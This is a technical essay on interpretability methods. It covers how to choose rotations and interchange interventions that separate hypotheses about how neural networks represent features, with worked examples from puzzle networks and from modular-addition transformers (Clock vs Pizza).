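The second turn provides the remaining 0.667 bits on average. It is needed only when the first turn leaves both m = 2 and m = 3 possible, which happens two-thirds of the time, and it then provides one bit. If we add the hypothesis that the network does not use the plane and give all four hypotheses equal probability, each turn splits them into two pairs and provides one bit.

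The probabilities should reflect what the experimenter already knows. If m = 1 has a probability of 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the 60-degree turn gives 0.722 bits and the 100-degree turn only 0.469, so the experimenter should run the 60-degree turn first.

An edit with more than two possible outcomes can give more than one bit of information. For example, if the weekdays are represented on a circle, rotating the activation by one-seventh of a turn shifts the answer by a different number of days for each of the six possible frequencies. If all six are equally likely, this one edit identifies the frequency, which gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits.

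Logits can also reveal more than labels. After the 100-degree turn, dividing the new logit by the old one gives −0.35, −0.82 and 1 for harmonics 1, 2 and 3, so one edit would be enough to tell them apart. This test works only if the logit is a pure cosine with no constant added.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also tried choosing edits by information gained per unit of effort, and choosing them at random. Every rule led to a correct certification when the true hypothesis was on the list, and the rules differed only in how much effort certification took. So if outcomes are noise-free and the experimenter continues until no edit separates the remaining hypotheses, choosing edits poorly wastes effort but doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion.

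### Noise and repeated inputs

The network's outputs don't always match even a correct hypothesis. Suppose each label differs from the true hypothesis's prediction with probability e, independently of the others. With e = 0.1, the expected gain from the 60-degree turn falls from 0.918 bits to 0.479.

To see how evidence accumulates over many edits, we can follow the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses. On an edit where they disagree, the observed label matches the true one with probability 1 − e and raises the log odds in its favour by ln((1 − e)/e). With probability e the label matches the false one and lowers them by the same amount. The average gain is therefore

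(1 − e) ln((1 − e)/e) − e ln((1 − e)/e) = (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e) nats,

where a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit, equal to 1.44 bits. An edit on which the hypotheses agree adds nothing. Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 takes 4.6 nats. With an error rate of 10 per cent each informative edit contributes 1.76 nats on average, so about three are enough, but at 30 per cent it contributes 0.34 and the experimenter needs about fourteen.

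This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is usually false for inputs near the same angle. These inputs share any error in the centre, in the plane and in the network's response at that angle. If the estimated centre is far enough off to put a point from 10 degrees on the wrong side of a boundary, a hundred inputs near 10 degrees may all fail together. The experimenter would then count one mistake as a hundred pieces of evidence against a true hypothesis.

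Under a standard formula for clustered data, n inputs whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent inputs. A hundred inputs are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and about nine if ρ is 0.1. The 49 weekday prompts that Engels and colleagues used contain only about seven stored angles. It is better to test many angles, or many turns where the data contain few angles, and to treat all the inputs near one angle as a single group when estimating uncertainty.

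### Choosing pairs for an interchange

The same rule applies to interchange interventions, where the experimenter chooses a base input, whose run is edited, and a source input, which supplies the replacement activation. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) pairs inputs so that the predicted answer always differs from the base's original answer, which means a network that ignores the swap cannot pass the test. The predicted answer should also differ from the source's answer, because otherwise an edit that carried over the source's finished answer would pass.

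One pair of questions from Feucht and colleagues separates four hypotheses. The base question is what month comes one month after July, and the source question is what month comes three months after January, so the original answers are August and April. If the swapped subspace stores the starting month, the new answer should be February. If it stores the number of months to add, the answer should be October. If it stores the final answer, the result should be April, and if later layers ignore it, the answer should remain August. April is the least specific result because replacing the entire activation could also produce it.

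Good pairs aren't always easy to recognise. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a network adds three numbers and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two first. The base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7. Swapping in the source's first partial sum should give 12 + 8 = 20, which differs from both original answers, 14 and 19. But the paper takes 3 + 9 to be 11 and so predicts 19, which means a network that simply copied the source's answer would pass the test.

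Even with the arithmetic corrected, the pair can't show which two numbers the network adds first. If the network adds the last two first, swapping that partial sum gives 4 + 16, which is also 20. Changing the source's last number from 7 to 5 makes the predictions differ. The result is then 20 if the network adds the first two numbers first and 18 if it adds the last two first. The source's own answer becomes 17, which differs from both.

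A wrong hypothesis can score well even when every possible pair is tested, if few of the pairs are informative. The small network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* mixes two yes-or-no inputs across two neurons and, without error, outputs "yes" only if both inputs are "yes". One wrong hypothesis is that its first neuron stores the first input. A calculation from the published weights shows that swapping this neuron gives the output predicted by that hypothesis for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, or 94 per cent. But the hypothesis predicts a change of output for only four of the 16. A network whose output never changed after the swap would score 75 per cent overall and zero on those four. The wrong hypothesis gets three of the four right, so only one of the 16 pairs exposes the error.

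The source can also come from a different task. To test whether Llama-3.1-8B adds months modulo 12 or as ordinary numbers, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations from month prompts into simple sums. Two months after January is March, and the swap should make the model output 3 under either hypothesis. Three months after December is also March, but the swap should produce 15 under ordinary addition and 3 under addition modulo 12. Only prompts that run past the end of the year distinguish the hypotheses, and in those the swaps favoured ordinary addition.

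### How MIB builds and scores its pairs

*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods for finding mechanisms in language models. One part tests how well methods find the set of components that produces a behaviour (a circuit), and the other tests how well they find where a model stores a particular variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark matches each original input with fixed counterfactual inputs so that every method gets the same test.

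The two parts of *MIB* define success differently. Edits outside a circuit should change the model's predictions as little as possible. A circuit that contained the whole model would pass trivially, which is one reason *MIB* takes size into account. Most tasks score the proposed location of a variable by interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the edited model agrees with the hypothesised algorithm. The benchmark excludes examples in which the model gets the base or any source wrong, so the scores don't measure how the model makes its mistakes.

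In the multiple-choice task, a model might first work out the position of the correct option and then look up its letter. Suppose the base has options A, B, C and D with the second correct, and the source has options Q, X, M and T with the fourth correct. The answer should change from B to D if the edited features store the position, or to T if they store the letter itself. *MIB* includes pairs that change only the position or only the letters, but pairs that change both are the ones that distinguish these two predictions.

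For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry from the units column. The base 17 + 25 carries a one and the source 30 + 47 doesn't, so swapping only the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. The source's answer is 77, far from the predicted 32. In each model's best layer, subspaces trained to isolate the carry reached 65 per cent accuracy for Llama-3.1 and 35 per cent for Gemma-2.

To interpret such scores, we need to know how often the carry differs between the two sums. If the final digits were random, the carry would be the same in both sums just over half the time, and a model that ignored every swap would score about 50 per cent. *MIB* warns more generally that naive sampling can underrepresent or exclude crucial cases.

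### Controls

An edit that separates all the listed hypotheses can still succeed or fail for an unrelated reason. Each of these controls rules out a different error.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Error it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random planes | Turns the activation in randomly chosen planes | Crediting the plane with an effect that any plane would have |
| Equal-sized edits | Moves the activation equally far in other directions | Mistaking the effect of a large change for the effect of the angle |
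| Wrong frequencies | Scores the same outputs against other frequencies' predictions | Accepting a frequency when another fits as well |
| Held-out inputs | Tests inputs that played no part in choosing the plane, centre or frequency | Fitting the hypothesis to peculiarities of the first inputs |
| Unrelated outputs | Checks answers that should not depend on the stored value | Mistaking general damage for a specific effect |
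| Logit margins | Records the lead of the top answer as well as the label | Missing effects too small to change the label |

Random planes also need the equal-sized control. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random plane contains on average 2/4,096 of an activation's squared length. The activation's projection onto the plane is therefore only about 2 per cent of its full length, and rotating it by 60 degrees in that plane barely moves it. An experimenter who matched the angle but not the distance moved could make almost any real circle look special.

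Random baselines can also show that a method performs badly. *MIB* includes tests on InterpBench, a collection of networks whose circuits are known. In those tests, a method that measured the effect of editing each connection separately scored 0.28, while randomly chosen circuits scored 0.44.

For weekdays, the wrong-frequency control requires no further runs, and each output after a one-step turn can match at most one frequency. With binary labels, the corresponding check uses wrong harmonics, which score much higher than wrong frequencies do for weekdays. Harmonics 1 and 5 predict the same label at 60 per cent of angles, so a 60 per cent success rate for harmonic 1 would not be evidence against harmonic 5.

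Held-out inputs vary in how much they differ from the training inputs. Feucht and colleagues drew 4,096 pairs from prompts that Llama answered correctly, trained their subspaces on 3,584 pairs and tested on the other 512. For weekdays, only 70 prompts qualified, so nearly all the test pairs must have been new combinations of prompts already used in training. Prompts with new wording would be a stricter check, especially when the experimenter has trained the subspace to make swaps between prompts succeed.

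Any detail adjusted after seeing the results needs the same care. When Feucht and colleagues swapped weekday activations into sums, the answers were consistently 4 higher than expected. They then used this offset to predict the results of the reverse swaps, from sums into weekday prompts, and the predictions were reasonably accurate. This is better evidence than the original fit because the reverse swaps weren't used to choose the offset.

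Checking other outputs can also rule out a rival explanation. If the subspace in the month prompts had carried only the name of the answer, swapping it into a sum should have made that month more likely. Feucht and colleagues found that the swap never raised the probability of any month.

For one of its tasks, completing a sentence with the right name, *MIB* scores a hypothesis by the squared difference between its predicted logits and the edited model's logits. This is a stricter test than matching labels, because the hypothesis must predict the size of the effect as well as its direction. It also helps separate hypotheses that agree on every label, such as Clock and Pizza, two algorithms that small networks can use for modular addition.

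## Tests on puzzle networks and planted geometries

Puzzle networks are small enough for several people to analyse the same layer and compare their conclusions. A recent example is *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot trained a network to answer eight yes-or-no questions about a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a person's name. At one layer, the features for seven of these questions were linear, meaning that each could be decoded from a single direction in the activations. Entrants had to find the eighth feature, explain how the network represented it, and then train a network with an even stranger representation.

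The eighth feature was whether the text mentions a country. This yes-or-no feature isn't periodic, but the network stores it in a plane where angle and radius carry different information, so the same edits can test it.

A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, produces the layer's 64 activations. Linear probes on these activations decoded the other seven features with about 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, but country with only 44.5 per cent, although the network itself answered the country question correctly 96.4 per cent of the time. Just before the ReLU, a linear probe could still decode country with 98.1 per cent accuracy from 53 of the 64 neurons. These neurons were negative for nearly every sentence, so the ReLU set them to zero and the signal the probe decoded had no effect on the answer.

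### Disc, slab and fold

The competition's runner-up described the country feature as a disc. They trained a probe that compressed the 64 activations into two numbers before predicting country, and it reached 97.3 per cent accuracy. In the plane defined by those two numbers, sentences that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie farther out. Direction from the centre alone predicted food with 98.3 per cent accuracy and sentiment with 98.0 per cent, but country with only 46.3 per cent. The probe's two directions were 61 degrees apart, so the runner-up replaced them with an orthonormal pair before measuring distances.

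Another entrant described a slab, a band with two parallel edges. The entrant fitted a probe that could use squares and products of the activations' main coordinates. Most of the probe's predictive power came from one axis, which pointed nearly the same way as the food direction (cosine 0.87). Sentences that mention a country lie near zero on the food axis, and other sentences lie on both sides. The squared position on that axis predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level.

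A third entry described a fold in which a country moves the activation one way along an axis if the sentence is about food and the opposite way if it isn't. Reversing the axis for sentences that aren't about food made the representation of country linear and raised a linear probe's accuracy from 43 to 93 per cent.

The slab and the fold are the same shape. Let u be the position on the food axis, positive for sentences about food and negative for the rest, and suppose the network answers "country" when |u| is below some limit c. The fold takes the absolute value of u by multiplying it by +1 for sentences about food and by −1 for the others, which turns the two-sided rule −c < u < c into the single threshold |u| < c.

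The direction that signals a country reverses with food, which the third entry called an exclusive-or (XOR) with food. The country label itself does not follow from the other labels. The entrant who described the slab tried XOR, AND and OR on every pair of the other seven labels, and none of the 63 combinations matched country more than 51.2 per cent of the time.

Unlike a slab, the disc is bounded in both directions of the plane, but it looks like a slab when seen edge-on. When the runner-up allowed the probe one number instead of two, its accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 94.7 per cent. The fit that produced the slab also depended less on a single direction than the word "slab" implies. Its strongest coefficient was −8.47, more than three times the size of any other. A quadratic boundary extends in proportion to one over the square root of its coefficient, so this boundary would reach at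 least 1.7 times as far along any other axis on which it closes. These coefficients describe an elongated ellipse at least as well as an endless band.

The descriptions could agree this closely because they all fit where the sentences lie. Choosing between them requires positions that the sentences leave empty.

### Moving along a radius

The runner-up edited the activations in the probe's plane and left the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Moving the activations of sentences without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer in 82.1 per cent of cases, and moving those of sentences with a country outwards changed it in 99.2 per cent. The other seven answers changed in only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of cases, which is good evidence that the edits did not damage the network in general.

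These results rule out later layers ignoring the plane. They also rule out a straight boundary through the centre, because a point moving outwards along a radius never crosses such a line. But they do not distinguish the disc from the slab. If a point at radius r lies at an angle θ from the food axis, then u = r cos θ, so |u| shrinks as the point moves inwards and grows as it moves outwards. A slab would therefore produce the same changes unless the point's radius is exactly parallel to the slab's edges.

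A map of the whole plane is more informative. The runner-up placed activations at positions across the plane, again with the other dimensions fixed, and the network output "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it. This closed boundary is evidence against an unlimited slab, because moving parallel to a slab's edges would never change the output.

The ellipse may also explain why inward moves failed more often than outward ones. A point moved inward to a given radius can land inside the ellipse along its long axis but outside it along its short axis.

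To test whether the plane was necessary, the runner-up moved every sentence to the same average position in it. Accuracy on country fell to 50.1 per cent, while accuracy on each of the other seven features fell by at most about two percentage points. The runner-up concluded that no usable copy of the country information remained outside the plane.

This is probably right, but averaging is a weaker test for a disc than for a weekday circle. The average position is near the centre, which favours no day on the circle but here makes the network answer "country". About half the sentences mention a country, so a network that answered "country" every time would also score about 50 per cent. A weak backup path could exist and be overridden by the strong signal from the centre. Putting every sentence on the ellipse itself would be a stricter test, because the plane would then favour neither answer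 and even a weak backup could decide the label.

### The probe's plane and the network's plane

The later layers may not use the plane from which a probe can best decode a feature. To find the plane they do use, the runner-up calculated the gradient of the country output for each sentence. The gradient is the direction in the space of the 64 activations that changes the output fastest, and calculating it requires no probe or labels. Across all sentences, 97.3 per cent of the variation in the gradients lay in two dimensions.

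The overlap between this gradient plane and the probe's plane was 0.757, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes score about 0.18. Retraining the probe gave different planes. The most accurate probes had overlaps of 0.68 to 0.76, and less accurate ones had overlaps of around 0.33.

An overlap of 0.757 is far above chance, but the error could still be substantial. The chance score matches √(2/64) = 0.177, the value we would expect if the overlap is the root mean square of the cosines of the angles between the planes. If so, the two planes are about 41 degrees apart on average.

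This tilt could distort the shape of the boundary. If the network's own boundary is a circle in the gradient plane, its shape in the probe's plane depends on how the mismatch is distributed. If the two planes share one direction exactly, the whole mismatch is in the other direction, where the cosine is 0.38. An edit in the probe's plane would have to move 2.6 times as far along that direction to have the same effect, so the circle would appear as an ellipse 2.6 times as long as it is wide. If the mismatch were spread equally over both directions, the circle would still appear as a circle. The published overlap is compatible with both cases. Repeating the map in the gradient plane would show how much of the elongation comes from the network.

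The runner-up gave a different explanation, based on the next layer. The 16 neurons in that layer that matter most for country each detect whether a point has crossed a line in the plane, and the lines face outwards in different directions. The sum of their outputs approximates the distance from the centre. If the 16 detectors were identical and evenly spaced in direction, the sum would vary with angle only at harmonics 16, 32 and so on. The real detectors are unevenly spaced, which allows lower harmonics, and a component at harmonic 2 would stretch the circle into an ellipse. Both explanations could be partly correct.

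### What a rotation would show

The published edits moved points along a radius or across a grid. We can derive what a rotation about the centre at a fixed radius should do, assuming the angles are evenly spread.

For a disc, the answer depends only on r, so no rotation changes it. For a slab, the answer depends on |r cos θ|. A half-turn changes the sign of the cosine but not its absolute value, so the answers repeat every 180 degrees. In terms of harmonics,

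r² cos² θ = (r²/2)(1 + cos 2θ),

which is a constant plus harmonic 2. For a straight boundary, the answer depends on r cos θ, which is harmonic 1, and the answers repeat only after a full turn.

An ellipse combines two of these patterns. If its half-lengths are A and B, with A the longer, a point is inside when

r²(cos² θ/A² + sin² θ/B²) < 1.

Points closer to the centre than B are always inside, and points farther out than A are always outside, so at those radii the ellipse behaves like a disc. Between B and A, the answer depends on the angle and repeats every 180 degrees, as for a slab. With B = 1, A = 1.5 and r = 1.2, a point is inside if it lies within 42 degrees of the long axis.

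| Region where the answer is "country" | Answers changed by a quarter-turn | Answers changed by a half-turn | Answers repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0% | 0% | Any turn |
| Slab, with half the angles inside | 100% | 0% | 180° |
| Half-plane with its edge through the centre | 50% | 100% | 360° |
| Ellipse in the example above | 94% | 0% | 180° |
| Plane ignored | 0% | 0% | Any turn |

The half-turn fails to separate four of the five rows. The quarter-turn does better, but it cannot distinguish the disc from a network that ignores the plane without radial moves.

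A half-turn in this plane is expected to leave the food answer unchanged. Food can be read almost perfectly from the direction in the plane, but removing all the information in the plane hardly affected the food answer, so the network must be able to get food from the other 62 dimensions. The food answer therefore probably won't work as a control. If it did change while the country answer stayed the same, that would prove the edit had reached the later layers.

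Given the runner-up's ellipse, some rotations should change the country answer for sentences at radii between the ellipse's two half-lengths. An experimenter who took "disc" literally might see those changes as evidence that the plane was wrong. Recording the logit at many angles would avoid this mistake. If the logit is a quadratic function of the two coordinates, a rotation can produce only harmonics 1 and 2. Harmonic 2 then measures how elongated the boundary is, and harmonic 1 appears if the boundary's centre differs from the centre of rotation. Doubling the radius multiplies harmonic 2 by four and harmonic 1 by two.

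### A planted sphere and a planted helix

Another entrant, who received an honourable mention, chose the shape first and then trained a network to use it. The entrant reserved three of the 64 activations for the country feature and restricted them to a chosen surface. In one network, these three activations formed a sphere, with country sentences on an inner shell and other sentences on an outer one. In a second network, they formed a tube around a helix, with country sentences closer to the helix.

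At first the training rewarded only correct answers and correct placement, and the placement succeeded. Distance from the centre of the sphere predicted country with an AUC of 0.9998, and distance from the helix predicted it with an AUC of 0.9996. A plot of either network would have shown exactly the shape the entrant had planted.

The entrant then replaced the three channels with typical "country" and "no country" values and compared the network's outputs. The average difference in the country logit was 0.019 for the sphere and 0.039 for the helix. A change of 0.019 alters the predicted probability by at most half a percentage point. The later layers computed the country logit almost entirely from the other 61 channels, where a linear probe could also decode country nearly perfectly.

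These are unusually clear examples of a representation that is present but not used. In an ordinary trained network, a failed edit might mean that the experimenter chose the wrong subspace. Here the entrant had built the subspace and knew exactly where it was, which rules out that explanation.

The entrant then changed the training to reward the later layers for responding to the three channels. After this change, the same edit moved the country logit by 3.08 for the sphere and 1.90 for the helix. If the logit starts at -1.54, a rise of 3.08 increases the predicted probability of "country" from about 18 to 82 per cent. The shape was decodable with an AUC above 0.99 both before and after the training change, so the decoding score did not reflect the difference.

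The larger effect is partly a result of how the entrant trained the networks, because the training had rewarded success on this very edit. Other tests give better evidence. After a further round of training, which raised the two effects to 3.50 and 2.69, the entrant ran several of them on a balanced set of held-out sentences:

| Test on the final networks | Sphere | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for country after setting the three channels to zero | 0.532 | 0.565 |
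| Average shift in the country logit after swapping the channels between sentences | 4.44 | 7.19 |
| Size of that shift relative to the average shift in the other seven logits | 92 | 128 |
| Total fall in the country logit as the radius moves from inner to outer | 3.50 | 5.17 |

The swap exchanged channels between sentences that mention a country and sentences that don't. It is more convincing than inserting typical values because it used positions that the network had produced. In the last test, the logit fell at every step along the path, as we would expect if the later layers respond to distance and not just to the two endpoints.

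Zeroing gives every sentence the same values in the three channels, so any remaining ability to rank the sentences must come from the other 61. If zero favoured one answer, the AUC would not be affected, because it does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. The AUCs after zeroing were slightly above 0.5, which suggests a weak backup path. Linear probes on the other 61 channels gave a similar result, with AUCs of about 0.57 for both networks.

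Rotation should affect the two shapes differently. For the sphere, any rotation about the centre should leave the country answer unchanged, as with a disc. For the helix, rotating a point about the long axis usually moves it off the curve, so rotation alone could change the answer. To keep the point at the same distance from the curve, the experimenter also has to move it along the axis, as a screw advances when it turns. This works only away from the two ends. These predictions follow from the geometry, and nobody has reported testing them on these networks.

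The runner-up planted a code with no fixed location. Three other features of the sentence (whether it is a question, mentions a number and mentions a colour) selected one of eight neurons, and the selected neuron stored whether the sentence mentions a country. A partner neuron stored the opposite value. Rewriting the selected pair changed the country answer 94.5 per cent of the time, and setting all eight neurons to a neutral value reduced accuracy to 50.3 per cent. But rewriting a randomly chosen pair that the sentence had not selected also changed the answer 28.7 per cent of the time, which should never happen under the planted rule. The first two tests alone would have made the network appear to follow the rule almost perfectly.

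### Casper's transformer challenge

Puzzles of this kind go back at least to 2023, when Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two of them. He wanted to know whether methods for analysing networks would work on problems their users had not picked. In both puzzles, entrants had to recover the function that had produced the training labels. Casper describes the results in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

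The first network classified images of handwritten digits. Its labelling function gave 1 to images very close to or very far from a particular image and 0 to those at a medium distance. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors for the image and for its opposite. It output 1 if either responded, which is the slab's rule with the labels reversed.

The second network was a transformer with one layer, and its labelling function was partly periodic. It took two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and calculated a score z:

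1. Start with z = 0, and add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5 and add the result to z.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 1 if z is at least 0, and otherwise 0. Only the third step is periodic, in x^1.5 rather than x. For x from 26 to 31 the remainder is always 4, but for 100, 101, 102 and 103 it is 0, 7, 6 and 5. In a plot of the labels for all the pairs, with one row for each x, this step produces horizontal bars at irregular intervals. Storing x as an angle at one frequency would not be enough to calculate the remainder, because equal steps in x change the remainder by different amounts.

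The network matched the labelling function on 98.6 per cent of all 12,769 pairs, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that it had not learned the formula. The transformer's attention controls how much information it takes from each number. When they fixed the attention at its average values, the network still gave the same label as before for 92.9 per cent of pairs. They then found two directions in the 128-dimensional activations after the attention step. A rule that assigned the label 1 when the activation exceeded a threshold along both directions reproduced 97.4 per cent of the original network's labels.

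The researchers tested the rule by adding random vectors to the activations and predicting the new label from the two thresholds. The predictions held for small vectors but soon failed as the vectors got larger. The researchers suggested this happened because large edits produced activations unlike any the network normally has, and because the later layers only approximate the rule.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's most thorough test was causal scrubbing, which replaces parts of an activation with parts from other inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks whether the output stays the same. Their hypothesis implied that 126 of the 128 directions did not matter, so they replaced those with values from random inputs. In the remaining two directions, they exchanged values that lay on the same side of the threshold. If the value in one direction was below its threshold, they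 also replaced the other with any value, because a label of 1 required both to exceed their thresholds. With all these replacements, the network kept about 94 per cent of its labels.

This is strong evidence that the two directions carry most of what the network uses. It is much weaker evidence of how the network calculates them, because the test began at the activations after the attention step. The hypothesis also predicted an unchanged label for every replacement, which other hypotheses can predict too.

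Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the network had memorised the pattern of labels in a compressed form and filled in the gaps from nearby points. If so, nobody could recover the original formula from its weights. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk", because it explained the network without finding the labelling function. He also pointed out that it did not explain why the network had learned the irregular bars well but made its mistakes near the curved boundaries.

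One possible reason is that the periodic step depends only on x. The network learns a separate list of numbers for each of the 113 values of x, so it can store the remainder's effect for each value without calculating a remainder. Each value also appears in many training pairs, which gives the network many chances to learn it. The curved boundaries depend on x and y together, so they can't be stored in such a simple table. If this explanation is right, high accuracy on the periodic part of a task is poor evidence that a network computes a periodic function, at least when the inputs are few enough to memorise.

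Another researcher later analysed the same network and proposed a different account, in which the network learns a colour pattern for each row of the plot, such as "0 then 1", and the approximate points where the label changes. When the researcher removed all but four neurons, chosen to represent four ways of filling in a row, the network still produced 98.7 per cent of its original labels. Attention also seemed to matter more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected. When the researcher fixed six of the eight attention heads at their averages, the network kept 98.9 per cent of its labels.

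The two accounts may be compatible, because the two directions come before the neurons in the calculation. But the researcher thought the first account might be partly wrong, and noted that a mistaken explanation would then have passed causal scrubbing. The scores of 97.4 and 98.7 per cent cannot settle the question, since both measure agreement on ordinary inputs. The researcher also used a similar row-by-row method to set the weights of another transformer by hand, and that transformer reproduced the labelling function exactly. A transformer can therefore compute the function this way, although the trained one may work differently.

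## Networks trained on modular addition

The transformer in Casper's second puzzle may have memorised its periodic step. Memorisation alone can't explain the success of networks trained to add two numbers modulo a prime, because they give the right answer even for pairs that were not in their training data. Researchers agree that many of these networks represent the two numbers as angles on circles, but disagree about how the networks get from those angles to the angle of the sum.

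### Five circles and a trigonometric identity

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues gave the account that later work builds on or disputes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

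Each number enters the network as an embedding of 128 activations. A Fourier transform across the 113 numbers found only six frequencies of any strength in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Two identities then give the point for the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

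sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The output weights compare this point with the angle wc for each candidate answer c. The logit for c is the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies w.

After its attention step, this transformer has a block of 512 neurons (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). The weights from these neurons to the logits act almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, and the part outside them is less than 0.55 per cent of the total size. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activations. The ten directions therefore form a bottleneck of five planes, which Nanda and colleagues tested by ablation. They measured the loss, the average of −ln(the probability given to the right answer). Guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers would give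 a loss of 4.73.

| Edit | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in each neuron | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components of the logits, all at key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any single key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the key frequencies slightly improved the network's performance, which suggests that the removed components were left over from memorising.

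The jump to 5.27 was almost guaranteed, because the step from neurons to logits is linear and responds to hardly anything outside the ten directions that were removed. The connection that skips the MLP could have provided a backup path, but replacing its contribution with its average left the accuracy unchanged. The ablations therefore establish where the network represents the angle of the sum and that it needs this angle, but not how the neurons compute it.

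During training, the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the held-out pairs between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but ablating the key frequencies from the logits made the answers on the training pairs increasingly worse. The network was moving from memorised answers to circles well before its behaviour on new pairs improved. Its ordinary outputs on the training pairs could not have revealed this change.

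### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that similar networks can compute the angle of the sum in a different way. They trained a standard one-layer transformer and a network with constant attention, which always weighted the two numbers equally, to add modulo 59. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles.

They call the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock. In their version it has three steps:

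1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb.
2. Multiply their coordinates, as in the identities above, to get a point at the angle w(a + b).
3. Compare that point with each candidate's angle, which gives the logit cos(w(a + b − c)).

The alternative, which they call the Pizza, starts from the same circle but doesn't multiply:

1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb.
2. Average the two points.
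3. Use absolute values to turn the average into a point at the angle w(a + b), which lies closer to the centre when the average does.
4. Compare that point with each candidate's angle, which gives the logit |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The averages lie inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre, so the region for each answer looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

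The methods suit different parts of a transformer. Attention weights depend on the input and multiply it, so attention can compute the products that the Clock needs. A network without adjustable attention must rely on its ReLUs, two of which can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

### Why the average has half the answer's angle

The formula given earlier for the average of two circle points follows from the rules for adding two cosines or two sines, such as cos wa + cos wb = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2). The average lies at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the answer's angle, and at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, the average lies in the opposite direction.

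A clock face makes this easier to see. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so the answer 4 stands at 120 degrees. These four pairs all add up to 4 modulo 12:

| Pair | Their angles | Direction of the average | Length of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 30°, 90° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 0°, 120° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | 180°, 300° | 240° | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | 150°, 330° | None | 0 |

The later layers have to give the same answer at 60 and 240 degrees. Doubling the angle does this, because twice 60 is 120 and twice 240 is 480, which is also 120 after a full turn. The readout therefore has harmonic 2. Two numbers exactly opposite each other on the circle give no direction to double, so a Pizza network with a single circle can't answer for that pair. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close.

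Turning the average by φ should turn the Pizza's answer by 2φ, so a half-turn changes nothing. The Clock's point is already at the full angle, so turning it by φ should turn the answer by φ. For a network with one circle of frequency 1 and a modulus of 59, a turn of one step (6.1 degrees) should raise the answer by 2 under Pizza and by 1 under Clock. With several circles, the experimenter has to turn all the planes coherently, as in the earlier two-frequency example, but a half-turn of every plane needs no matching of frequencies. That half-turn should reverse the sign of every Clock logit, moving the right answer from the highest logit to the lowest, and leave the Pizza's logits unchanged.

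A fine sweep could also show how the network does the doubling. Zhong and colleagues describe a simple version that uses |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, where t is the angle of the average. This approximation is accurate to within 0.17. The left side contains harmonics 2, 6, 10 and so on, with harmonic 6 about 9 per cent as strong as harmonic 2, so a network that used only this formula would show a weak harmonic 6 in the sweep. The trained networks they examined use more neurons and a more complicated version.

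### Rotating the inputs does not separate them

Rotating the embeddings of a and b would be simpler than finding a plane to rotate deeper in the network, because the location of the embeddings is known. But under ideal conditions with one frequency, this rotation gives the same label for both methods. The entries in the table follow from the two logit formulas, with u = w(a + b − c) and v = w(a − b)/2.

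| Edit | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | cos u | \|cos v\| cos u |
| Turn a by φ | cos(u + φ) | \|cos(v + φ/2)\| cos(u + φ) |
| Turn a and b by φ | cos(u + 2φ) | \|cos v\| cos(u + 2φ) |
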